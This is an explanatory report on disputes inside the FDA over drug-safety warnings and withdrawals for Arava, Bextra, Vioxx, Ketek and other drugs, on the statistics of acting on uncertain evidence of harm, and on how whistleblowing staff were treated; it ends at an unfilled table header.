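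In March 2003 an advisory committee met to discuss Arava. The review division presented its own analysis of the safety data and did not let the safety staff present theirs, on the grounds that the staff's analysis lacked scientific merit. The division believed that some of the staff's cases were not acute liver failure and that the staff had wrongly blamed the drug for others. The committee voted unanimously that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

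The FDA had made the disagreement partly public. Lawrence Journal-World's *FDA panel debates risks of arthritis drugs* reported that the day before the committee discussed Arava, the agency posted an analysis on its website that recommended a ban. But committee members could not hear the safety staff defend their view or question them about the disputed cases. If the analysis was weak, the new-drug office could have criticised it at the meeting, where outside experts could have judged both sides.

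The safety office's epidemiologists and evaluators then asked their managers for a policy on who should present safety data, but got no written answer. The drug centre's director and deputy director sent a memo alleging that the consult showed a "bias toward concluding that the risk is as large as possible". In 2004 the new-drug office also stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting his analysis of antidepressants in children. That office's director later told GAO the decision was a mistake.

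Arava stayed on sale, but the FDA strengthened its warnings. In June 2003 the agency added a more prominent liver warning, although the committee had thought the old one sufficient, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Arava physical function claim, liver toxicity warning*. The FDA (2010) later added severe liver injury to the drug's boxed warning.

### Bextra: one more analysis

The new-drug office accepted the safety staff's advice on Bextra only after asking for two more analyses. The company had reported severe skin reactions in 2002, within a year of the drug's approval, and the FDA had quickly agreed to a label change. In July 2003 safety staff recommended adding another type of skin reaction to the warnings. The new-drug office did not reply, and a former manager later told GAO that the label already covered the most severe forms.

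In March 2004 the safety staff recommended a boxed warning for Bextra. Its reporting rate for these reactions was 13 times that of Vioxx, and doctors could not easily prevent them because so little was known about who was at risk. Two division directors in the safety office agreed, but the new-drug office did not.

It first asked for a comparison with an antibiotic that, like Bextra, contained sulfa, a common cause of allergic reactions. The safety staff called this inappropriate because the antibiotic had been on the market for more than 30 years and treated short, potentially fatal illnesses, whereas Bextra was a new drug for long-term pain. They made the comparison anyway, and Bextra had the higher rate.

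The new-drug office then asked them to compare Bextra with three other arthritis drugs. One of these, Mobic, had no reported cases. In August 2004, five months after the recommendation, the new-drug office agreed to seek a boxed warning, having seen this result and learned of at least four deaths. The FDA did not announce the new label until December.

The Mobic comparison was useful because it suggested that patients could take a similar drug with less risk. But the safety staff had already shown that Bextra had a much higher rate than either Celebrex or Vioxx. Without a criterion for a boxed warning, they could not know how much more evidence they needed. Meanwhile, doctors kept prescribing Bextra under the weaker label.

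### Propulsid: one more label change

Both offices agreed that Propulsid, the heartburn drug, could disturb the heart's rhythm, but they disagreed about what to do. In 1995 the FDA twice strengthened the label, the second time with a boxed warning, mainly to stop patients combining Propulsid with certain other drugs. An epidemiologist in the safety office then reviewed 46 reports of serious rhythm disturbances and found that most of the patients had not been taking those drugs. The epidemiologist concluded that Propulsid itself might be responsible and recommended that the label give equal prominence to heart and kidney disease as risk factors. A second review in August 1997 repeated the advice on risk factors. The FDA added heart disease and similar conditions to the boxed warning in 1998.

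By then some staff wanted to do more than change the label. In June 1997 the new-drug office had set up a task force with members from both offices. The task force considered whether Propulsid should be withdrawn, and the new-drug office's own medical officer for the drug told a meeting of senior managers that it should be. The division that had dealt with Seldane, an antihistamine with a similar heart risk, advised its colleagues to gather evidence that doctors were prescribing Propulsid in dangerous combinations despite the warnings. The FDA chose to keep changing the label. While the task force was still at work, the agency also approved a new, fast-dissolving Propulsid tablet.

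By May 1998 the FDA had received 187 reports of heart problems, including 38 deaths. The expanded warning that year did not significantly reduce improper prescribing. Staff later told an internal review that they were frustrated with repeated label changes that mostly failed to reduce the harm. One staff member pointed out that the growing list of restrictions made it harder to use the drug as directed. The FDA scheduled a public committee meeting for April 2000, but the company announced in March that it would withdraw the drug.

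The Propulsid case does not fit Graham's account of reviewers defending a drug they had approved, because the medical officer who tried and failed to get Propulsid withdrawn worked in the office that had approved it. A separate safety office might have helped the epidemiologists, but it would not have given more power to a dissenter inside the new-drug office.

### Lotronex: the edited presentation

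Graham's account of Lotronex is about control over which options a committee could consider. The drug treated irritable bowel syndrome but could damage the bowel by reducing its blood supply. After it left the market, patients asked for it back. The FDA acknowledged in a letter that the condition could be debilitating and told patients that careful controls would be essential for safe use.

Two advisory committees, including the one on drug safety, considered whether to bring back Lotronex on 23 April 2002. A safety reviewer was due to present ways of restricting its use. According to Graham, the new-drug office censored the list of options, and the director of the reviewing office that had approved the drug removed material from her talk. Graham said managers in the safety office learned of this and ignored it. The committees recommended bringing the drug back, and the FDA did so under a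 programme in which participating doctors agreed to report serious harm.

Graham heard about the editing from the reviewer and did not see it himself, and GAO's case studies did not include Lotronex. If his account is right, officials who favoured the drug's return shortened the list from which the committees chose. The committees might still have made the same choice from the full list.

### The case for the new-drug office

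Staff in both offices told GAO that they usually agreed about what to do. For example, they agreed about Baycol, a cholesterol drug that could cause fatal muscle breakdown. In spring 2001 a safety evaluator told the new-drug office's medical officer about deaths, especially at the highest dose. The officer found the data alarming and asked for more analysis. The two offices met jointly with the company that summer, and it withdrew the drug in August. The safety staff never had to make a formal recommendation. It is hard to say how typical this was, because the safety office kept no record of how often the new-drug office followed its advice.

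The safety staff could also win a disagreement. In 2003 they advised against testing Bextra in children because of the skin reactions. The new-drug office thought the drug might help children who could not tolerate other painkillers, but according to a former manager, it deferred to the safety staff.

The new-drug office had clinical knowledge that the safety office often lacked. Its medical staff included specialists in the relevant diseases, who knew what other treatments patients could take and how well those worked. Safety staff studied harm across whole populations and did not usually use data from clinical trials. Managers and new-drug staff complained that some of the safety office's consults were too long and academic. In the Arava case, the panel and outside specialists gave them some grounds for doubting the consult's conclusions.

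There is also a good argument for letting one office weigh benefit against harm. Kweder warned the senators that focusing too much on a drug's risks can mean forgetting its benefits. An office responsible only for preventing harm gets the blame when a drug kills people but little credit when a risky drug helps them, so it may be too quick to ban drugs. Graham answered that safety staff who help to approve a drug become partly responsible for it. He wanted a separate group that could take "a fresh look" once the drug was on sale.

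Even if one person should make the final decision, it need not be someone who reviewed the drug. The head of the drug centre, for example, could weigh its benefits and harms. Having a single decision-maker also does not justify keeping safety staff away from a committee or leaving their advice unanswered. GAO's recommendations left the final decision with the new-drug office. GAO asked the FDA to track safety recommendations and what followed from them, finish a long-delayed policy on major safety decisions, make its dispute procedure more independent, and clarify the safety office's role at advisory committees.

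## How sure must safety staff be before a warning is justified?

GAO found no written criteria for acting on a drug's risks. Graham told the senators that the drug centre nonetheless applied a standard, and that it was far too high. He said officials treated a drug as safe until someone could show "with 95% or greater certainty" that it was not. He called this an almost insurmountable barrier because such certainty often required extremely large studies, and "those large studies can't be done".

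He said that most people take an umbrella if the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, but the drug centre would leave it at home until the chance reached 95%. He then asked the senators to imagine a pistol with 100 chambers. If 95 of them held bullets, he said, the drug centre would agree that the gun was loaded, but if only 90 did, it would conclude that the gun was not loaded and the drug was safe.

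Graham accepted the same standard for testing whether a drug works, because it keeps ineffective drugs off the market. But when the standard is used to decide whether a drug does harm, any remaining doubt counts in the drug's favour.

The drug centre did not always apply so strict a rule. According to GAO, adverse event reports were the main basis for FDA safety actions, from label changes to withdrawals. In March 2005 the FDA announced a boxed warning about a possible cancer risk for two eczema creams, Protopic and Elidel, after reports of lymphoma and skin cancer, although it had no long-term studies. Graham's description better fits disputes about common illnesses, where adverse event reports are weak evidence and officials looked to trials instead.

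### What a p-value measures

The 95% comes from a statistical convention. Researchers assume that the drug has no effect on the harm, then calculate the **p-value**, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. They call the result statistically significant if the p-value is no higher than a cut-off fixed in advance, the **significance level**, which is usually 0.05, or 5%.

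A p-value is calculated by assuming that the drug has no effect, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drug is harmful (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). To estimate the probability of harm, safety staff also need to know how plausible the harm was beforehand and how much **power** the study had. Power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if a harm of a stated size is real.

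Suppose that safety staff test 1,000 suspected harms in trials with 80% power, and that 100 of the harms are real. The trials will detect 80 of these. Chance will also make the drug look significantly harmful in about 22 of the other 900 trials, and significantly protective in another 22. About 78% of the apparent harms will therefore be real. If 500 of the suspected harms were real instead of 100, the share would be 97%. These averages include results with very small p-values. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is weaker evidence, and when only 100 of the 1,000 suspected harms are real, a harm with that p-value has only about a 35% chance of being real.

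The pistol analogy is therefore misleading. In the first case above, a p-value of 0.10 would mean bullets in about 18 of the 100 chambers, not 90. Graham's mistake is common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstanding of these measures, even among researchers, doctors and statistics teachers.

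### Why "no significant harm" can mean very little

Graham was right that officials should not treat a drug as safe merely because a study found no statistically significant harm. Suppose a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.5%. A one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group has only about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. If staff thought before the trial that the chance of this harm was 10%, a non-significant result should lower their estimate only to about 9%. The same result from a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the harm should lower it to about 2%.

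*Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, a review, found that 47% of trials reported p-values for harms recorded as yes or no, although they lacked the statistical power for such tests. One trial compared the blood thinner clopidogrel with a placebo in 171 patients and reported "no significant increase" in adverse events. The trial had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it observed. Its results were compatible with anything from a fall of 17 percentage points in the rate of adverse events to a rise of nearly 7.

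The FDA faced the same problem when it approved Vioxx in 1999. Its medical reviewer noticed that in six-week studies, heart attacks, strokes and similar events were more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo, and wrote that settling the question would take a larger database. Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee that finding no evidence of a risk among 5,000 patients was "pretty reassuring". But Psaty pointed out that only 371 patients had taken the 12.5 mg dose for a year or more, and 381 the 25 mg dose. At the illustrative rates above, those 752 people would have had seven or eight heart attacks in a year if Vioxx did not raise the risk and about 11 if it did.

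One way to reduce the danger of false reassurance is to ask how large a harm the study can rule out. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* recommends checking the upper end of the confidence interval for this. The non-significant Kaiser result for standard-dose Vioxx, for example, could not rule out a doubled risk.

Safety staff can also consider all the studies together. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant on its own, but the combined p-value is 0.01. An official who dismissed each study in turn would miss the harm. The combined evidence must also include studies that found no extra risk, such as Merck's Alzheimer's trials.

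### How large a study must be

The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the yearly rate of the harm without the drug, and p₂ is the rate with it. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The table applies the formula to two illustrative harms.

| | Heart attack | Liver failure |
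|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate without the drug | 1% | 1 per 100,000 |
| Yearly rate with the drug | 1.5% | 10 per 100,000 |
| Patients needed in each group for a year | about 7,700 | about 107,000 |
| Excess cases among a million users in a year | 5,000 | 90 |

The drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by ten, but cases are so rare that the trial still needs far more patients. Even with 107,000 people in each group, researchers would expect only about 11 cases among those taking the drug and one among those not taking it. A trial with 214,000 patients is unlikely to be run. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, acknowledges that trials cannot detect differences between groups in uncommon or rare harms.

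The heart attack trial would need about 15,400 patients in all, roughly twice as many as VIGOR, which would be expensive but possible. Psaty urged companies to start large, long trials early for any drug that many people would take for years, as the makers of cholesterol-lowering statins had done. Graham's written claim that large studies "can't be done" was therefore too sweeping. In his spoken testimony he said, more accurately, that they usually were not done or could not be done.

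People outside the trial could also be harmed while staff wait for the result. The trial would record about 116 heart attacks on the drug and 77 off it. If a million other people took the drug during that year, they would suffer 5,000 extra heart attacks.

### When to act on uncertain evidence

The umbrella analogy is better than the pistol one because it concerns what to do at a given probability. People carry umbrellas when the chance of rain is well below 95%, because carrying one needlessly is a small nuisance. The same reasoning gives a rule for drugs.

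Let q be the probability that the drug causes the harm. Let L be the cost of restricting the drug wrongly, when it is harmless, and H the cost of delaying wrongly, when it is harmful. The expected cost of restricting it is (1 − q) × L, and the expected cost of waiting is q × H. Restriction is the better choice when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × L, which means:

q > L / (L + H)

Two honest offices can apply this rule to the same data and disagree. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that a painkiller causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year among a million users, but they differ about how much good it does. The drug-safety office values the drug's benefits as much as preventing 500 heart attacks a year, since patients can take other painkillers. The new-drug office puts the figure at 2,500, because its doctors know of patients for whom other painkillers haven't worked. Wrongly restricting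 the drug loses these benefits. The net harm from wrongly delaying a restriction is 5,000 heart attacks a year minus the benefits that patients keep.

| Illustrative values, in heart attacks a year | Drug-safety office | New-drug office |
|---|---|---|
| L, cost of a wrong restriction | 500 | 2,500 |
| H, cost of a wrong delay | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Probability needed to act | 10% | 50% |
| Decision at 30% | Restrict | Wait |

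Neither office has misread the evidence. More data would end the dispute only if it moved the probability below 10% or above 50%. Otherwise the offices would have to agree on what the drug is worth to patients, which a significance test does not measure.

A 95% threshold makes sense only if wrongly restricting a drug does 19 times as much harm as wrongly delaying a restriction. In this example, losing the painkiller's benefits would have to be as bad as 4,750 heart attacks a year. Graham's objection to such a threshold therefore holds even though he made a mistake about p-values.

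The rule also implies that a measure needs more evidence if it would do more damage when mistaken. Withdrawing a drug takes it from everyone, so it needs more evidence than adding a sentence to the label. The FDA's labelling standards partly follow this pattern. A new warning requires "reasonable evidence" that the drug causes the harm, while an addition to the list of adverse reactions requires only "some basis to believe" that it does (FDA, 2008). Neither standard sets a percentage. Separate FDA guidance covers which hazards are significant enough to include among the warnings.

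These phrases leave room for argument. In 2002 the FDA put the heart risk of Vioxx under "Precautions", a less prominent part of the label than "Warnings". Yet hormone replacement therapy received a boxed warning about heart risks after a large trial. Psaty told the committee that the public health reason for the difference was unclear. Kweder said that choosing between the two sections was difficult and that the FDA was about to merge them.

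The consumer group Public Citizen objected when the FDA proposed to require evidence of causation even for warnings that companies add before the agency approves them. It argued that the standard for requiring a company to warn need not also be the standard for allowing it to, and that the proposed limit could delay early warnings.

The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected statistical significance as a universal test in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), where a drug company argued that reports of harm mattered to its investors only if they were statistically significant. The justices observed that medical experts and the FDA routinely infer causation from other kinds of evidence, according to *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. But they also held that such reports alone do not show that a drug caused the harm,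 according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*. The case concerned securities law and did not change what the FDA requires.

### Trials against observational studies

The two offices could also disagree about the probability of harm itself, because they trusted different kinds of evidence. Graham compared the people who would eventually take a drug to an envelope, and the patients in its trials to the stamp on it. Observational studies try to cover everyone who takes the drug. Kweder replied that the strength of data from a placebo-controlled trial "cannot be over-emphasized". She said the FDA had hoped the Kaiser study would help but had not expected a definitive answer from it.

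The new-drug office's best argument was **confounding**, the kind of difference between users and non-users that had misled researchers about hormone replacement therapy. Suppose people with heart disease have a 3% yearly risk of a heart attack and everyone else has a 0.5% risk. A new painkiller has no effect on the heart, but doctors tend to give it to sicker patients, so 40% of its users have heart disease, compared with 20% of people on older painkillers. The yearly heart attack rate will be 1.5% among users of the new drug and 1% among the others, so the harmless drug will appear to raise the risk by half.

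A larger study would not correct this error but would produce a smaller p-value, because the difference between the groups is real even though the drug did not cause it. Researchers can compare patients with similar medical histories, but only if someone recorded the relevant facts. Graham's team had data on 23 risk factors for heart attacks, but not on obesity. In a large enough trial, random assignment tends to balance such factors, including unrecorded ones.

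Confounding is a much better explanation for small increases than for large ones. In the example above, at least 80% of the new drug's users but no more than 4% of the others would need to have heart disease to create a false fivefold increase. The new-drug office therefore had more reason to doubt the Kaiser estimate of about 1.5 for the standard dose than the estimate of about 3.6 for the high dose.

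Random assignment does not help if the trial leaves out the patients most at risk. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford doctor who had worked as a consultant for Merck, testified that company emails from 1997 discussed keeping people with weak hearts out of trials so that heart problems would not show up. Psaty said that excluding patients with recent heart disease, and those taking aspirin, made it easier to find a benefit for the stomach and harder to find harm to the heart. Trials and observational studies have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. When nobody is running a suitable trial, officials who insist on one are in effect choosing to take no action on the drug.

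### The price of false alarms

A lower threshold of evidence catches more real harms but raises more false alarms. In the earlier illustration, trials of 1,000 suspected harms detected 80 of the 100 real ones and raised about 22 false alarms. If staff relaxed the significance level from 5% to 20%, they would detect about 94 real harms but raise 90 false alarms. The change would add 14 correct warnings and 68 mistaken ones, so it is worthwhile only if wrongly delaying action does at least about five times as much harm as wrongly restricting a drug.

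False alarms become more common when researchers look for many harms at once. If they test a harmless drug for 100 unrelated harms at the 5% level, two or three will probably appear significantly more common in people taking it. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that makes real harms harder to detect. The review of harm reporting found only three trials that had made such a correction.

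Senator Don Nickles reminded the hearing that lives were at stake on both sides, since patients can also die without a drug they need. The harm from a false alarm depends on how doctors respond. Graham told the senators that ordinary label changes did not alter what doctors prescribed. If he was right, such changes have little effect on patients, whether or not the warning is correct. Safety staff who want to protect patients must then argue for stronger measures, which do more harm if the staff are wrong.

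## What happened to other FDA staff who raised safety concerns?

The case of Andrew Mosholder, the colleague Graham had mentioned to the senators, is the best documented of those below. Mosholder described it under oath to a House subcommittee on 23 September 2004, a week before Merck withdrew Vioxx, with his superiors sitting behind him. Other staff clashed with their managers over the antibiotic Ketek and the diabetes drugs Avandia and Rezulin.

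### Andrew Mosholder and antidepressants for children

Mosholder, a child psychiatrist, had reviewed psychiatric drugs in the new-drug office for ten years before he moved to the drug-safety office. While reviewing trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children, he noticed that its maker had recorded some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term for rapid mood changes. The FDA asked the company to look again. In May 2003 the company reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children on Paxil than among those on placebo. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), Russell Katz, who headed the psychiatric-drug division, then asked for Mosholder by name to study the problem.

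At the FDA's request, the makers of eight other antidepressants searched their trial records for words such as "overdose" and fragments such as "suic". Mosholder analysed the results and counted 108 suicide-related events among about 4,100 children, with 74 events in children on a drug and 34 in children on placebo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Sat on Report Linking Suicide, Drugs*. No child in the trials had died by suicide. Among children with depression, serious events were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo, a statistically significant difference. He recommended discouraging the use of these drugs in depressed children, particularly drugs other than Prozac, the only one the FDA had approved for them. British regulators had the same data and had already advised against the others in December 2003.

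Katz's division thought the conclusion was premature because it did not trust how the companies had classified events. One company had counted a girl slapping her own face as a suicide attempt. Others had counted children cutting themselves superficially or swallowing a few pills in front of their parents. The companies had also searched their records in different ways, and at least one had not hidden from its staff which children were taking the drug.

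Mosholder's main result left out trivial cases, such as the girl who slapped her face. It used only serious events, mostly those that threatened life or put a child in hospital. Robert Temple, a senior official in the drug centre, had cited a similar case to a journalist as a flaw in the analysis. He told the subcommittee that he was embarrassed to have done so, because Mosholder had excluded such cases.

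The remaining dispute was about what kind of error the data might contain. Mosholder argued that careless classification would tend to hide a real risk. Suppose a drug doubles the number of suicidal events, from 20 on placebo to 40 in a group of the same size. If companies wrongly add 20 harmless incidents to each group, the totals become 40 and 60, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Temple accepted this but was worried about a different error. Suppose the drug makes some children agitated but has no effect on suicidal behaviour, and each group has 20 real events. If companies record 20 agitated outbursts in the drug group as suicidal, the totals become 20 and 40, and the drug wrongly appears to double the risk.

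This was a good reason to have independent experts review each case again. In the autumn of 2003, before Mosholder finished his report, the FDA had begun arranging for specialists at Columbia University to do so. The specialists would not know which children had taken a drug.

### What managers did with Mosholder's analysis

An advisory committee was due to discuss the question on 2 February 2004. A draft agenda from December gave Mosholder 45 minutes to present the trial results. On 6 January Katz telephoned to say that someone else would present them, because Mosholder had reached a different view from the division's.

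The new-drug office also wanted Mosholder to present reporting rates based on adverse event reports. He thought the rates were useless here because suicidal behaviour is part of the illness that the drugs treat. He believed the office wanted them for completeness. Grassley, however, wrote in a letter published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004) that the rates would have given the public a "false sense of security". Mosholder presented the number of reports without the rates.

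The committee did not hear his analysis, but it heard more about the risk than some accounts suggest. Thomas Laughren, Katz's deputy, presented the results of each trial, many of which had more suicidal events on the drug. He did not present the combined result or the separate figures for serious events. Katz told the committee that some reviewers thought the data already established a link.

In a March letter reproduced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Questions FDA's Handling of Research on Antidepressants, Suicide* (2004), Grassley asked the FDA about a "script" that managers had reportedly given Mosholder. The word was only partly accurate. Mosholder testified that a supervisor had told him to prepare brief remarks in case a committee member asked about his analysis. A draft obtained by the Los Angeles Times contained his own figures and italicized advice to make no recommendations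 and acknowledge the limits of his work. Nobody on the committee asked, so he never gave the remarks.

Managers also tried to change what he recommended. According to Grassley's June letter, someone told Mosholder that he might be able to present if he modified his recommendations, and new ones were drafted for him. In his testimony, Mosholder recalled an email from Anne Trontell, the safety office's deputy director, suggesting that he advise caution with all the drugs instead of steering doctors towards Prozac. He placed this discussion around the time he was finishing his final report in March, after the committee had met, and did not describe the change as a condition for presenting. He refused to make it. Trontell and another manager then signed the report with memos explaining why they disagreed. This was the FDA's normal procedure and left his conclusions intact.

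Grassley's investigators concluded that Mosholder lost his place on the agenda more because of his recommendations than because of the quality of his data. A senior official had told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the study was not "finalized", but staff told the investigators that the FDA regularly presented unfinished consults to committees. One employee said that the new-drug office preferred consults to be "sterile", because a recommendation forced it to "do something". This supports Graham's claim that managers discouraged recommendations, but not his separate claim that they deleted them.

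### The leak inquiry and the edited statement

The *Chronicle* revealed on 1 February that Mosholder would not present his findings. On 3 March two agents from the FDA's Office of Internal Affairs interviewed him about the leak. He told them in writing, under penalty of perjury, that he was not the source.

The FDA told Grassley that the inquiry was meant to determine whether someone had improperly disclosed sensitive information. Grassley called this answer untrue or, at best, misleading. Drug-safety staff had told his investigators that the agency was hunting for the leaker, who would probably suffer severe consequences if found. The two descriptions are closer than he suggested, since investigating an improper disclosure involves trying to find out who made it. But the inquiry did frighten staff, whatever its purpose.

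When Senate investigators asked to interview Mosholder, he wanted to give them the same statement so that he would not accidentally contradict himself. FDA lawyers advised him to remove the names of other employees and every mention of the internal inquiry, which was still open. He accepted the cuts but wanted the document to show that he had made them. In an email that a subcommittee member read aloud at the hearing, one lawyer objected that noting the omissions "simply invites the Committee to ask further questions". Mosholder replied that he was "uncomfortable with concealing" that the document was not new.

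The FDA had legitimate reasons to protect the names and an open investigation, but neither required hiding that something was missing. In the end, the agency closed the inquiry before his interview, and he handed over the statement with only the names removed.

### What the Columbia review found

The Columbia experts finished their classifications in July 2004. Using them, FDA analyst Tarek Hammad found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were 1.8 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo. Mosholder had found a ratio of 1.9. In Hammad's analysis, about 2% of children on placebo had such an event, compared with roughly 3.5% to 4% of those on a drug.

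Mosholder's advice to favour Prozac looked weaker by then. He had favoured it partly because it seemed not to carry the risk, but a new trial in depressed teenagers found more suicidal events among those taking Prozac too. The trial also found that Prozac relieved depression, so the reason to prefer it was now its benefits.

Mosholder presented his work when the advisory committee met again in September. The committee voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning on all antidepressants, and the FDA agreed the following month. Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says* describes the warning at the time a later committee revisited it.

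FDA officials defended the delay. Katz said that errors in an early analysis could have "disastrous consequences" in either direction, according to CBS News' *Antidepressant Warnings Weighed*. The agency feared that parents would mistake Mosholder's conclusion for its own and stop treatment that was helping their children. It had advised against Paxil for depressed children in June 2003, and in March 2004 it asked companies to warn doctors to watch all patients closely when they started an antidepressant. But the FDA said in the March announcement that it had not concluded that the drugs made patients worse.

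The risk of alarming parents was a reason to explain the disagreement carefully, but as with Arava, the committee could still have heard both sides. Temple nearly accepted this when he told the subcommittee, "We could probably have done that and offered our own critique".

### David Ross, Ketek and a fraudulent trial

The dispute over the antibiotic Ketek began in 2001, before the drug's approval, when FDA reviewers and an advisory committee worried that it might harm the liver, heart and eyesight. The FDA asked for more safety data, so the manufacturer ran Study 3014, with about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 sites. The manufacturer completed the study, including enrollment, within five months and reported that Ketek was as safe as other antibiotics.

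FDA inspectors then found that the doctor who had recruited the most patients had invented some of them and falsified data on others. The doctor later went to prison. The company had paid $400 for each patient, according to *Ketek* (2008), an account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. The inspectors eventually visited ten sites and recommended four for criminal investigation.

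On 8 January 2003 the FDA presented Study 3014 to an advisory committee without mentioning these problems, and the committee recommended approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists added that a scientist had objected and that managers had ordered the scientist to present the data anyway.

The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach (2007), defended the decision in a statement to Congress. He said that inspectors had visited only three sites by the time of the meeting and that their findings were preliminary. The company had assured the FDA that the serious problems were confined to one site. Agency policy also forbade staff to publicly reveal a pending investigation, and officials expected to weigh the committee's advice against whatever the inspectors found later.

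They did so. Two weeks after the meeting, the FDA declined to approve Ketek and asked for more information. It eventually discarded Study 3014 because the company had failed to detect obvious problems with the data. These facts count against the charge that officials used a fraudulent trial to get the drug approved, but they do not justify what happened at the meeting. Inspections of three sites out of 1,800 revealed very little about the others, and the worst problem was at the largest site. If confidentiality prevented the FDA from describing the problem, it could have postponed the meeting or left the study out.

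The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004 based on other trials and adverse event reports from abroad, where patients had used the drug an estimated 3.7 million times. David Ross, one of the FDA reviewers, later testified that management was so determined to approve it that "I was pressured to soften my review". Ross and other critics objected that the foreign reports could not replace a controlled safety trial.

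Von Eschenbach replied that foreign reports had often informed FDA decisions, but in most of his examples the reports had revealed a harm that led the FDA to reject a drug or add a warning. Reports can reveal a harm much more easily than they can rule one out. The drug centre had distrusted the same kind of evidence when safety staff used it against Arava.

### "Traded from the team"

Three cases of serious liver damage at one medical centre, one of them fatal, drew public attention to Ketek in January 2006. In its announcement about the cases, the FDA cited Study 3014 as evidence that the drug was safe, although it had discarded the study two years earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. By April the agency had reports of 12 cases of liver failure and 23 of acute liver injury, and four patients had died. The drug-safety office estimated in a review that Ketek caused liver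 failure about four times as often as other antibiotics.

Rosemary Johann-Liang, a manager in the drug-safety office, argued for stopping trials of Ketek in nearly 4,000 infants and children with ear infections and tonsillitis. She could not see how one less day of earache justified a risk of fatal liver failure. The company paused the trials in June 2006. Graham and another official, Charles Cooper, had also expressed doubts about the drug.

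That year, while Grassley was investigating the approval and newspapers were reporting the dissent, von Eschenbach met with staff, including Ross and Johann-Liang. He reportedly told them to keep their disagreements "inside the locker room" and said anyone who spoke outside the agency would be "traded from the team". The Union of Concerned Scientists took these quotations from a *New York Times* article. Von Eschenbach's prepared statement to Congress the following March did not mention the meeting.

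A commissioner can reasonably ask staff to argue internally first, but GAO found in 2006 that nobody had used the FDA's formal procedures for resolving disputes about drugs already on sale. The agency also failed to give staff a letter dated 27 April 2006 explaining their right to speak to Congress, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientific Integrity at Risk* (2019). Staff who heard the commissioner's remark but had not received the letter could easily have thought they would lose their jobs for cooperating with Grassley.

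Ross testified at a House hearing in February 2007. By then he worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs, and John Powers, another former FDA reviewer of Ketek, worked for a private contractor. The subcommittee had subpoenaed its whistleblower witnesses so they could appear. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply* (2007), Ed Whitfield, the subcommittee's senior Republican, pointed out that neither the manufacturer nor the officials who favoured approval were there to reply. Von Eschenbach replied for the agency at a second hearing in March.

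The day before the first hearing, the FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for sinusitis and bronchitis, leaving pneumonia as the only approved use. Two advisory committees had recommended this in December. The FDA also added a boxed warning for patients with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. It had already strengthened the separate warning about liver damage in June 2006.

### Rosemary Johann-Liang and Avandia

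During the Ketek dispute, Johann-Liang was also in trouble over Avandia, a diabetes drug. Avandia can make the body retain fluid, which can cause or worsen heart failure. In early 2006, a safety reviewer recommended a boxed warning about this risk, and Johann-Liang signed the recommendation. The label already had a less prominent warning about heart failure, so the disagreement was mainly about how strongly to warn doctors.

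By her account, which became public in 2007, her superiors reprimanded her for signing. She said she also lost her responsibility for Avandia and her authority to approve such recommendations. She left the agency that year.

More than a year after she signed, the FDA asked the makers of Avandia and a similar drug, Actos, to add a boxed warning about heart failure, and it announced the new labels in August 2007. The FDA's request supports her judgement about the warning, but it cannot confirm what her superiors said to her or why. A separate dispute, over whether Avandia also caused heart attacks, had brought the drug to public attention that May.

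### Robert Misbin and Rezulin

Two doctors in the FDA's new-drug office opposed Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused fatal liver failure, at different times. Both cases became public mainly through reporting by David Willman, who won a Pulitzer Prize in 2001 for articles about unsafe drugs. The FDA decided to remove Rezulin because newer drugs, including Avandia, had become available.

John Gueriguian, the first medical officer to review Rezulin, recommended against approval in 1996, partly because of the drug's possible effects on the liver. Willman reported that the manufacturer complained about Gueriguian's intemperate language and that the FDA took him off the review. The advisory committee supported the drug that December without hearing his objections. If he had insulted the company, managers had a reason to replace him, but not to disregard his scientific findings.

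Robert Misbin, another medical officer, urged the FDA to withdraw Rezulin after it went on sale. Managers had relied on stronger warnings and regular liver tests to control the risk. Misbin thought these measures had failed and that patients now had safer alternatives. He took his concerns to members of Congress in early 2000. Willman reported that the FDA then investigated Misbin over the release of internal documents and threatened to dismiss him. The manufacturer withdrew Rezulin in March 2000 at the FDA's request.

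Neither doctor worked in the drug-safety office. Their cases, like the Propulsid dispute, suggest that a reviewer could face resistance even inside the office that made the decisions.

### Which methods are documented?

The table separates facts established by official records, sworn testimony or the FDA's own statements from claims that depend on a dissenter's account or press reports.

| Method | Documented | Alleged |
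|---|---|---|
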